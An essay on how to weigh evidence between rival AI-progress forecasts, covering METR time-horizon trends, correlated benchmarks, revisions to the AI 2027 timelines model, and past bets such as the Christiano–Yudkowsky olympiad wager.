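The example measures time in doublings, so its dates depend on how fast AI is improving. With a first doubling of 207 days, three periods last 1.7 years, six last 3.4 years, and B reaches infinity after 5.7 years. With the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, the same points come after 0.9, 1.8 and 3 years. A few years of data therefore covers more doublings than it did in 2025. Two years would have left A and B almost indistinguishable at the old pace, but would take a forecaster past the point where they diverge at the new one.

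However, adopting the new pace is itself a refit. If a believer in constant doubling switches from 207 days to 3.6 months, the comparison with a version of B that also starts at 3.6 months restarts from zero.

Faster progress also brings AI sooner to time horizons that nobody yet knows how to measure. Starting from the November figure of 27 hours, A predicts a time horizon of 216 hours after three periods and B predicts 282, or roughly five and seven weeks of full-time work. After six periods, A predicts about 1,700 hours and B about 11,000, or roughly ten months and more than five years of one person's work. To tell those predictions apart, METR would need tasks that long and some idea of how long people take to do them. In January it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and was relying on estimates for the rest.

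So assuming a constant error overstates how strong the evidence is. The sixth measurement accounts for most of the six-period result, and it would contribute 0.9 nats instead of 3.6 if its error were two doublings instead of one.

The task-length scale may stop working beyond some length. Cotra doubts that many tasks are intrinsically a year long, because large projects tend to break into pieces that several workers can do in parallel. An AI that handles 80-hour tasks consistently might then keep making progress on far larger projects, and a measured jump from months to years would mean less than it appears to. She thinks splitting projects up this way probably won't work fully. Fithian raises a related statistical worry that difficulty may not keep rising steadily with human working time as tasks get longer. A flat stretch in difficulty among tasks of several hundred hours, like the known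 one between 2 and 30 minutes, could produce the whole 2.7-doubling gap between A and B without any acceleration in underlying ability.

### Why twenty benchmarks are not twenty observations

If one series of measurements discriminates poorly, adding more series can help. There are plenty of AI benchmarks, but twenty of them provide less than twenty times the evidence of one, because their errors are not independent.

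We can treat a benchmark score as the sum of an underlying ability, shared across benchmarks, and noise specific to that benchmark. A and B are models of the underlying ability, which never follows a smooth curve exactly. When a company discovers a better way of training, or a large AI model comes out three months late, all the scores land above or below the curve together. Averaging across benchmarks cancels the benchmark-specific noise but doesn't remove these shared deviations.

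A standard formula shows how much this costs. If n measurements have equally large errors and every pair of errors has the correlation ρ, their average is as precise as that of this many independent measurements:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation ρ between benchmarks is 0.1, twenty benchmarks provide as much evidence as 6.9 independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, they provide as much as 1.9, and adding more cannot raise that number above 2, because the limit is 1/ρ.

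The true correlation between the errors of AI benchmarks is hard to pin down. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between AI systems in which tasks they complete, which can serve only as an illustration because it compares systems, not benchmarks. At that correlation, twenty benchmarks would have an effective number of 1.35 independent benchmarks. In the example, after three periods with A fixed, twenty independent series would yield 1.6 nats, a ratio of 5, while twenty series correlated at 0.73 would yield 0.11 nats, a ratio of 1.1. Someone who started from even odds and multiplied the twenty ratios together would therefore report odds of 5 to 1 when the evidence supports only 1.1 to 1.

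The same redundancy appears inside a single benchmark. METR runs each AI several times on every task. Fithian calculates that if these runs were independent given the length of the task, the AI would either always succeed or always fail in about 60% of the sets of runs. The observed share was 83%.

METR reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each of the remaining tasks, the correlation between two runs at the same task is two-thirds, and six runs at one task give as much information about its general success rate as 1.4 independent runs. Testing it on new tasks would therefore improve the estimate much more than repeating the same ones.

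Correlation can also work in a forecaster's favour. The formula for the effective number assumes that A and B differ by the same amount on every benchmark. But a second indicator on which the two models agree can still help if its errors are correlated with those of the first. It can't distinguish between the models on its own, but it reveals part of the common error, which the forecaster can subtract. With a correlation of 0.73, this increases the evidence from the first indicator by a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.73²), or 2.1. Spending on computing power might be such an indicator. If both models expected the same spending and it came in unexpectedly high, a simultaneous jump in benchmark scores would be weaker evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

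## How adjustable assumptions absorb surprises

The calculations so far compared growth curves. A working model of AI progress contains more than a curve, which gives it two more ways to fit near-term data even if it is wrong about the long run. First, the cause that rival models disagree about may have had almost no effect yet. Second, when a prediction fails, modellers can often correct a secondary assumption and keep the main structure.

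### A cause that has barely begun to act

The AI Futures Model is a feedback model that tracks effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of AI software. Its first major milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. One module adds up the work of people and AI agents to estimate coding uplift. Higher uplift speeds up software research, which increases effective compute and raises uplift further.

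With no help from AI, uplift is 1, so (uplift − 1) measures the extra speed that AI provides. In the model described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), this quantity grows almost exponentially until the Automated Coder is close. A simplified version uses only three numbers. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time of (uplift − 1) at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The simplified version contains no feedback loop. Someone who expects bottlenecks later could accept the same growth curve for the first year.

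The near-exponential growth comes from the way the full model treats automation. The share of coding tasks that AI can do, f, follows a logistic curve as AI becomes more capable. We can write this as f = c·E / (1 + E), where c is the ceiling and E grows exponentially if capability rises steadily. With Kwa's formula for uplift, 1 / (1 − f), a little algebra gives

uplift − 1 = c·E / (1 − (c − 1)·E)

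If c is exactly 100%, the right-hand side is E, a pure exponential. Lifland and his co-authors set the ceiling above 100%, because a ceiling of exactly 100% would leave people better than AI at some important coding tasks forever. With their ceiling, AI reaches 100% on a definite date and automates everything. Someone who believes in bottlenecks might choose a ceiling below 100%. The table shows uplift under three invented ceilings, with E doubling every five months.

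| Months from now | Ceiling of 95% | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 105% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 3 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.7 |
| 15 | 6.8 | 9 | 13 |
| 20 | 9.9 | 17 | 57 |

With a ceiling of 95%, uplift never exceeds 20, while with a ceiling of 105%, AI can do every task after 22 months. Yet after ten months the outer columns differ from the middle one by only 11 to 13%, which is small compared with the range of uplift estimates Kokotajlo weighed in August 2026, from 1.04 to 4. Whether AI will ever do the last few tasks is one of the main questions in the dispute, but it hardly affects the early numbers.

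A modest coding uplift also has little effect on AI progress as a whole. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model's code set the current pace of AI progress equal to the pace people would have achieved without AI's help. Its authors dropped this approximation when they judged that AI had begun to speed up progress noticeably. So when they fitted earlier versions to the current rate of progress, they treated AI's help, the disputed cause, as if it had no effect yet.

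The same is largely true of the straight-line forecasts through 2026 in *AI 2027*. If computing power grows as before, the scenario's 50% boost to algorithmic progress in early 2026 speeds up overall progress by only about 25%, because *AI 2027* estimates that better algorithms supply only about half of AI progress and growth in computing power supplies the rest. Six months in the scenario therefore contain about seven and a half months of ordinary progress, and a trend forecast with no feedback could easily be wrong by those extra six weeks. For 2027, when the feedback takes over, *AI 2027* estimates that events might plausibly run up to about five times faster or slower than it describes, so a year of the scenario could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

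### Why a failed prediction does not identify the faulty assumption

In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a theory yields predictions only when combined with auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the starting conditions and whatever else affects the result. If a prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions must be false, but the failure doesn't show which. The American philosopher W. V. Quine later argued that people can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, if they change enough of their other beliefs. Philosophers call the combined point the Duhem–Quine thesis.

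Bayes' rule shows how much a failed prediction should still count against a model's structure. Suppose the structure and one auxiliary assumption together rule out a result, but the result has a 50% chance if at least one of them is false. Suppose also that the assumption has a 50% chance of being true, whether or not the structure is right. If the structure is right, the result can occur only when the assumption is false, so its probability is 25%, compared with 50% if the structure is wrong. Observing the result therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 against the structure.

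Someone who was 90% sure of the structure should now be 82% sure of it, and 91% sure that the assumption was false. Someone who was 20% sure of the structure should now be 11% sure of it, and should think the assumption almost as likely to be true as before. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the first will say the model needs a small correction and the second will say it has failed again.

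If the assumption had probability a beforehand, the ratio against the structure is 1 / (1 − a), which is 2 for an assumption that was 50% likely and 10 for one that was 90% likely. A failed prediction therefore counts heavily against a structure only if people were confident in the auxiliary assumptions in advance. Many of the AI Futures Model's 33 numbers are guesses, so most of its possible failures could easily be explained by a wrong guess.

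### Revising uplift and the bar for an Automated Coder

One of these guesses failed soon after *AI 2027* came out. METR found in a randomised controlled trial that experienced open-source developers took longer over tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo then lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025, as they report in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. Kokotajlo has since said that the trend line was lower than he had thought, but that its slope was much as he had expected.

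In the simplified uplift model, an error in the current level of uplift doesn't change the forecast much. Halving today's (uplift − 1) delays the Automated Coder by one doubling time, or five months. The extreme estimates from 2026 come from a later METR study, which produced figures between 1.04 and 1.2, and an April survey of Anthropic's staff, which gave an average of 4. METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The lowest and highest values of (uplift − 1), 0.04 and 3, differ by a factor of 75. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, the low value puts the Automated Coder in spring 2030 and the high value puts it in September 2027.

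Lowering the level was a sound response to a direct measurement. The evidence for the slope is weaker because it comes largely from employees' reports of their own speed. In Anthropic's surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months for (uplift − 1). Lifland and his co-authors lengthened that to 3.5 months because the latest model was above the company's usual trend. Kokotajlo then settled on five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who had the impression that growth was slower.

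Another revision, in April 2026, shortened the forecast. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need a three-year time horizon at an 80% success rate, but he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

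At a constant doubling time of four months, cutting the requirement to a third brings the milestone forward by about six months. METR measures doubling times, so outsiders can check that part of the revision, but nobody can measure the time horizon an Automated Coder needs until one exists. Lowering the requirement was reasonable after seeing an AI that was more useful than expected, but it meant that Opus 4.6 shortened the forecast twice, once as a new point on METR's trend and once through the requirement. The same strengths may well explain both. By August the group was unsure whether any finite time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, and it came to prefer uplift as a guide.

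Neither revision cast doubt on the feedback loop itself, and the August forecasts show that the loop is compatible with very different timelines. All three authors used the same model and then adjusted its output using their own judgement. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. If there is still no Automated Coder in 2040, Kokotajlo's forecast will have failed badly, while Lifland's interval will still have 30 years to run.

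### Six curves through the same points

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, mainly arguing that neither data nor strong theoretical argument supported the model's structure. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the model's superexponential curve reaches infinity after 45 months, whatever the starting time horizon. A Reddit user had tested this by changing the starting value in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a difference of about 36 doublings. The median date for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly more demanding than the Automated Coder, was then 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

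The physicist also fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's data. They matched the past about equally well, but one went to infinity before 2030 and the other put the 2030 time horizon at a few months. Another chart had six curves, each with a plausible argument about which data to trust. The table shows when those six curves reach two time horizons, at an 80% success rate, that different *AI 2027* forecasters had thought sufficient for a superhuman coder.

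| Assumption | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The fast pace of 2024–2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run pace continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress stops at 10 hours | never | never |

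titotal endorsed none of them. The first two have since failed as drawn, because the longest time horizon that METR had reported by November 2026 was 27 hours, and that was at a 50% success rate. But a supporter of the first curve can change 20% to 10%, and a supporter of the second can lengthen the first doubling. Both curves then fit again and still go to infinity. As the earlier comparison of fixed and refitted exponentials showed, such freedom can remove most of the evidence.

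Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He accepted several corrections, including that a graph the authors had circulated did not represent the model's typical output, and he awarded titotal $500. He also thought it better to guess at an important factor than to leave it out for lack of data. He defended publishing the model on the grounds that it was the "least bad" available, let readers see where the forecast came from, and gave others something to criticise and build on. A fuller reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, later rejected most of the criticisms and maintained that the mistakes did not make the model bad.

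The critique supports the case for publishing models. Because the equations were public, titotal could run them backwards, and found that they implied a much larger speed-up of AI research since 2022 than the 3 to 30% that one of the forecasters had estimated. No one can test a prose argument this way. But publishing a model doesn't make its fit to past data more informative. If a different curve could have matched the same data, the match is weak evidence for the chosen curve.

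### Grading the scenario by its speed

*AI 2027* contains many dated predictions, so Lifland and Kokotajlo could check it without choosing a curve. In February 2026 they graded 15 numerical predictions for 2025, estimating for each one how fast reality had moved relative to the scenario. They averaged the results by category, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and got an overall pace of about 65% of the scenario's. Averaging over the individual predictions would have given 75%.

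The grade then feeds into a new forecast. In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or roughly December 2027 to mid-2029. The new forecast also allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moves the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

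This procedure changes the dates of the scenario's events but not their order. A pace of 40% or 150% would also have changed only the dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo do check whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but they give no threshold for deciding this.

The individual grades varied so widely that a single speed describes them poorly. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. Uplift scored only 17%, mainly because progress was measured from the original starting estimate, which was too high. METR's time horizons grew at 104% of the predicted pace when compared with a typical run of the 2025 model, but at 66%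 when compared with the faulty graph.

Other misses can't be measured as a speed. In the scenario, China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026 and directs most of its new chips to a single site. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* counts this prediction as a miss because its authors think they would probably have heard if it had happened.

By August the authors had raised their estimate of the pace from 65% to between 70 and 90%. New data account for part of the rise, but they had also changed what they graded. They removed old predictions, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, and began to grade public and internal uplift separately. Dropping expired predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace. It also took some of the scenario's worst results out of the average, so the rise doesn't by itself show that AI had caught up with the scenario. The largest remaining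 error was in public attention to AI, where their chosen survey showed no progress. The authors wondered whether they should have picked a better measure.

Even a perfect grade would not determine the odds between the feedback and bottleneck models, because grading does not use the rival model's prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the feedback model predicted 100% of the scenario's pace and the bottleneck model 60%, both with a standard error of 30 percentage points. An observed pace of 65% would then favour the bottleneck model by about 2 to 1, while a pace of 80%, the middle of the August range, would favour neither. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that, with the data available by the end of 2026, it would be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

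### When revision is learning

Nineteenth-century astronomers faced this problem twice. Uranus did not follow the path that Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, attributed the discrepancy to an unknown planet and calculated where that planet should be. Observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position in 1846. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan. No search confirmed it, and in 1915 Einstein accounted for the oddity with a new theory of gravity.

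Le Verrier was justified in making both revisions because each gave astronomers a place to look and so could be proved wrong. Changing Vulcan's predicted orbit after every unsuccessful search would have protected Newton's theory from refutation. The difference is whether a revision has support besides the failed prediction it was made to explain, and whether it leads to a new prediction that could turn out wrong.

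METR's trial gave the *AI 2027* team that kind of separate support for lowering uplift. The August version of the AI Futures Model also simulates the time it takes to train a new AI, which earlier versions left out. The team had good reason to add this whatever the latest data showed, and it made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model. Lowering the time horizon required for an Automated Coder is harder to defend in this way, because no measurement could have shown the new figure to be wrong before the milestone arrived.

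A forecaster can also put a number on an outcome that did not happen. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. The doubling time did shorten, from a historical 210 days to about 135, but he saw none of the very large jumps those arguments had suggested. This did test the arguments, though the test would have been stricter if he had published the eight-hour figure beforehand.

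Written records make it possible to tell later whether forecasters revised a model because they learned something or only to protect it. The most useful entry is the probability they gave each auxiliary assumption before the data arrived, because that determines how much a failed prediction should count against the model's core structure. Forecasters can also state in advance which results would make them abandon that structure rather than just move its dates. When they revise a model, they can keep scoring the old version alongside the new one, including predictions whose dates have passed, and list the rival model's probabilities in the same table.

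The AI Futures Project already does much of this. It keeps dated forecasts online and published the spreadsheet behind its first grading. The team also tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters in August, and disclosed that Lifland had seen the simplified model's output before he set his uplift figures. That matters because Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident when uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave him similar dates. He had guessed the parameters for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters would be.

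The August forecasts were dated, so Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) could check them in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that even the most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up the team now inferred. The team began looking for the parameter or modelling choice at fault.

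## Attempts to find near-term disagreements to bet on

Rival modellers can also look for evidence that distinguishes their models by asking each other where their forecasts for the next few years differ. Betting suits this purpose because both sides must commit to a probability before they know the result. People with opposed views of AI's long-run course have tried several times since 2021 to find such disagreements, and have found very little to bet on.

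### Christiano and Yudkowsky on takeoff

In late 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent researchers on AI risk, debated takeoff speeds, meaning how fast AI would go from having modest effects to transforming the world. Christiano expected a gradual takeoff, with AI speeding up the whole economy before it surpassed people. Yudkowsky expected modest economic effects until some AI crossed a threshold and then improved itself extremely fast. Both believed in a feedback model but disagreed about its structure.

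Christiano offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology. Yudkowsky had argued that events such as the victories of the Go program AlphaGo counted against the gradual view, and Christiano wanted a forecast that showed how the two views differed. He said that if both views led to the same predictions for the next five years, Yudkowsky could not later cite those years as support for his own.

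Yudkowsky thought he and Christiano found few bets because both expected fairly ordinary years until late in AI's development, and both forecast those years by extending straight lines. They also cared about different quantities. Christiano was willing to forecast revenue, investment and benchmark scores, while Yudkowsky cared about what new things AI could do and thought smooth curves were a poor guide to that. On machine translation, for instance, Christiano guessed that the market was worth about $100 million a year and would grow closer to twofold than tenfold annually. Yudkowsky thought use of it might jump but had no firm view on whether anyone could charge much for it.

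Yudkowsky expected more surprises than Christiano, but didn't know which ones. Such a difference produces many small disagreements and no large one. Christiano imagined eight events, each of which he would give a 4% chance and Yudkowsky 12%. If none of them happened, the likelihood ratio would be (0.96 / 0.88)^8, or about 2, in Christiano's favour. If exactly one happened, it would be about 1.6 in Yudkowsky's favour. Eight independent bets might therefore yield only about one bit of evidence.

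Christiano and Yudkowsky did find a large disagreement about economic growth, but it made a poor bet. Christiano thought it much more likely than Yudkowsky did that the world economy would double within four years at some point before AI brought the familiar world to an end. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano was happy to bet on this, but Yudkowsky could win only once the end was too near for another four years of growth. Christiano suggested paying out if growth reached 50% in one year after less than 10% the year before, but admitted that this was unsatisfying. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make a bold prediction too, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time.

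### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest that sets six hard mathematics problems for teams of school pupils. Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16% chance of being good enough for a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano at first thought this was well over five years away, but he raised his estimate after looking up past problems and medal thresholds, and ended at 8%. He gave AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025.

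If AI won gold, the likelihood ratio would be 16 to 8, or 2, in Yudkowsky's favour, which is one bit of evidence. If it did not, the ratio would be 92 to 84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, which is an eighth of a bit. Both men thought the less informative result was much more likely. On average, the bet would yield 0.05 bits if Yudkowsky's 16% was right and 0.04 if Christiano's 8% was. Twenty or more independent bets of this size would be needed to yield an average of one bit.

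Christiano first suggested that anyone who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight after a gold, and otherwise give Christiano 1.1 times Yudkowsky's. A commenter thought this far too strong and proposed factors of 1.05 and 1.005, since neither man had put much effort into the question. Another commenter replied that the original numbers follow if each man is treated as a forecaster in a pool. This commenter still favored a smaller update, because observers already had overlapping evidence about both men and because the bet compared a few hours of each man's thinking, while the interesting question was whose model was right. Christiano agreed that his numbers were unreasonable as advice and moved them to a footnote.

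Both factors can be correct, because one compares the two forecasts and the other compares the two theories of takeoff. The factor is 2 for the forecasts, but for the theories it depends on how much of the gap between 8% and 16% came from the theories rather than from unrelated guesses about olympiad problems. Suppose the dispute over takeoff moved the two men's forecasts equally far from 12%, in opposite directions. The factor for the theories is then 2 if the dispute explains the whole gap and 1.05 if it explains about 7% of it.

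Christiano had also written down how much an AI gold would change his views. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff, the abrupt kind that Yudkowsky expected, would rise from 30% to 50%. The first change multiplies the odds by 2 and the second by 2.3. He therefore thought an AI gold was more than twice as likely if the world was heading for a hard takeoff than if it was not. By the same figures, a miss should have lowered his 30% only to about 28%.

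He said the bet would mostly test one intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought it had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky favoured similar methods for proving theorems. It also would not test whether trends continue, since there was hardly any trend to extend. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, and it had little economic value, so the result could not show whether progress is smooth in crowded fields or whether heavy investment comes before a takeoff. Those were the points on which the two theories differed, and he and Yudkowsky had been unable to find a bet on any of them.

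AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad in July 2025. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's result, and OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental model. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison) quotes OpenAI's account that its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet.

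Before the contest, Christiano had posted detailed terms for conceding the bet in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to exist before the contest, work within the time limits and earn its medal without partial credit. While writing these terms, he noticed that Yudkowsky's prediction ran to the end of 2025, while his own covered only the contest in July. He would have given about 10% to a version that allowed attempts until December. Yudkowsky's 16% is 1.6 times that estimate, rather than twice, so the loosely worded deadline accounted for about a third of the one bit between their forecasts.

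The choice of problems mattered too. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), both companies' models solved the same five problems, just enough for gold, and failed on the sixth. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rated the five at 25 or below on his difficulty scale and the sixth at 50. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had as many problems rated that low. An olympiad normally has two hard problems, so the same models might have missed gold in a normal year. In May, a Google model had already solved a problem rated 30, so Epoch AI saw the gold as a gain in reliability more than a new ability.

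Yudkowsky won the bit, but the way AI reached gold seems to fit Christiano's theory at least as well as Yudkowsky's. A specialised Google system solved four of the six problems in 2024, and a year later two rival companies reached five at almost the same time. Christiano did not attribute all of the surprise to bad luck. Shortly before the contest, he wrote that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. After the market resolved, one commenter on the original post admitted losing track of which models of the world had produced the disagreement.

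### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven conditions

In April 2022 a post on LessWrong gave a more than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), offered in reply to bet up to $1,000. The bet could run until the start of 2026, at even odds, or until the start of 2030, at three to one in their favour. They would win if no more than one of seven events had happened by then. The table lists the seven events and Barnett's view of each some months later.

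| Event | Barnett's later comment |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A training run of over 10³⁰ operations, or on hardware worth $1 billion | Another three and a half years of the existing trend would be enough |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, with no calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine working |
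| Over 80% on the hardest programming problems in APPS | Wrong programs could pass the tests |
| Gold at the IMO | Christiano had probably exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that washes and puts away dishes reliably at near-human speed | Still a sound prediction |
| A self-driving Tesla that makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | He had not worked out what human-level driving meant in numbers |

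Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 one. Barnett conceded in March 2023, when he thought he would very probably lose but hadn't yet, and Besiroglu conceded that December. The olympiad gold in 2025 met one of the conditions.

The early concessions are at most weak evidence for short timelines, because a correct forecast is strong evidence only if the rival view made that outcome unlikely. One commenter argued that the bet had tested the three-to-seven-year forecast, that the forecast had passed, and that Barnett should now expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. But when Barnett made the bet, he thought it more than 50% likely that he would lose the 2030 version, which he took because the odds were generous. His long-timeline view therefore gave the takers' victory a probability above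 50%. No rival view can give it more than 100%, so the likelihood ratio from that victory had to be less than 2.

Barnett had chosen benchmarks because he considered them neutral between views of takeoff. Like people who expect a fast takeoff, he thought AI would do well on benchmarks before it had much economic effect. That made the terms acceptable to both sides, but it also meant that both sides expected much the same results. Forecasts of 2025 scores have the same problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that Lifland and Erdil differ less on how fast scores will rise than on what the scores mean.

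Some of Barnett's error was about the tests, not AI. He had thought MATH was hard partly because the best earlier score was only 6.9%, but that score came from a version of GPT-2, a small and already outdated model. When he later read through the problems, he found many that ordinary algebra software could solve. One could therefore blame a failed prediction about MATH on his unchecked assumption that the test was hard, rather than on his view of AI.

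The speed of progress was more informative than the loss. Over the two years to 2023, Barnett's median date for AI that radically transforms the human condition moved from about 2070 to 2047, and his median date for AI that merely scores very highly on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025. He said that current technology impressed him more than before but that his basic model was the same, with regulation, war and other factors still delaying the change from capable software to a transformed world.

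The small number of takers is hard to interpret. One commenter took it as a sign that people with short timelines did not believe in them, but even those who did could have had reasons to decline. The 2030 bet made sense only to someone who saw at least a 75% chance that two or more of the events would happen, and the original post had given its own forecast little more than a 30% chance. A winner would have gained 33% over nearly eight years, less than 4% a year, and money may be worth little to someone who expects a catastrophe. One way to reduce that last problem is for the sceptic to pay at the start and get the money back with a premium if no catastrophe has happened by the deadline.

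### The failed search of July 2025

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts to discuss the automation of AI research. The participants included Larsen from the *AI 2027* team, Kapoor from the normal-technology side, and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. Over two days they tried to find near-term questions on which the camps strongly disagreed, and to their surprise they found none.

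Participants in the wider workshop had the same difficulty. Those with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress towards full automation or slower progress and an early plateau. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that new data might not settle the matter, because the two groups made different assumptions about how AI research works. If AI began to write nearly all of a company's code, someone who thinks coding is the main constraint on research would expect a large acceleration, while someone who thinks the main constraint is computing power for experiments would not. The paper still recommends collecting far more data from inside AI companies.

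Carlini drafted the joint essay that appeared in Asterisk that November, and both camps revised it until they could all sign it. Besides agreeing that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI, they agreed on these expectations:

- Automating part of AI research will speed up the whole only moderately, because something else will become the bottleneck. AI will not work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI, and it will spread through the economy gradually.
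- By 2027 or 2028, AI may match or beat human experts on all the capability benchmarks that the leading companies were then reporting.
- At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website, or to work in settings that demand very high assurance.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Early that year, people will still do most jobs, and AI will be unable to discover new science independently.
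- AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet.

The prediction about science has fared worst. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reviews evidence from 2026 that includes a breakthrough in mathematics by OpenAI. For mathematics, at least, the prediction has failed more than two years early. Someone could still defend it by excluding mathematics from science or by reading "independently" strictly. But both camps made the prediction, so its failure need not change the odds between them.

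The prediction that AI will not work autonomously for long periods also looks weaker now. METR's longest measured time horizon is 27 hours, though this measures how long the tasks take humans rather than how long the AI works, and nobody defined "long" in the prediction.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to prepare ways of pacing automated AI research. The think tank IFP reads the letter as claiming that the companies are close to fully automating that research. If they are, the predicted date of strong AGI would be wrong, but the agreed bottleneck might still have held while automation was partial.

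Other results from 2026 fit the essay well. In July, Buntz (2026, *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*) reported that AI agents with a $3,000 budget had failed an open-ended research assignment. 80,000 Hours reported that AI was also still struggling to run a business. Rising benchmark scores also fit the essay.

### Agreement on what is likely, disagreement on how likely

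The essay's wording probably made the agreement look closer than it was. All five forecasters considered it "possible" that AI would soon match experts on the benchmarks, and none would be "that surprised" if AI still could not book flights in 2029. Two people who give an event a 20% and an 80% chance can both agree with statements like these. Christiano and Yudkowsky could have written a similar essay about the olympiad, since both expected AI to miss gold, but they still disagreed enough to bet on it.

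According to a footnote in Asterisk, the *AI 2027* team thought unreliability at simple tasks would plausibly disappear within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer. As an invented example, suppose the *AI 2027* team gave a 30% chance that AI would book flights reliably by the end of 2029, and Narayanan and Kapoor gave 10%. If it did, the likelihood ratio would be 3 in favour of the *AI 2027* team. If it didn't, the ratio would be 90 to 70, or about 1.3, in favour of Narayanan and Kapoor.

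The gap is wider for strong AGI. When they signed, Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, and they noted that they agreed "only barely" that it would probably not arrive before 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it any time soon. If Kokotajlo gave it a 40% chance of arriving before 2029 and they gave it 2%, the evidence would favour him by 20 to 1 if it arrived and them by about 1.6 to 1 if it did not. The search therefore failed only in the sense that it found no event that one camp thought likely and the other unlikely.

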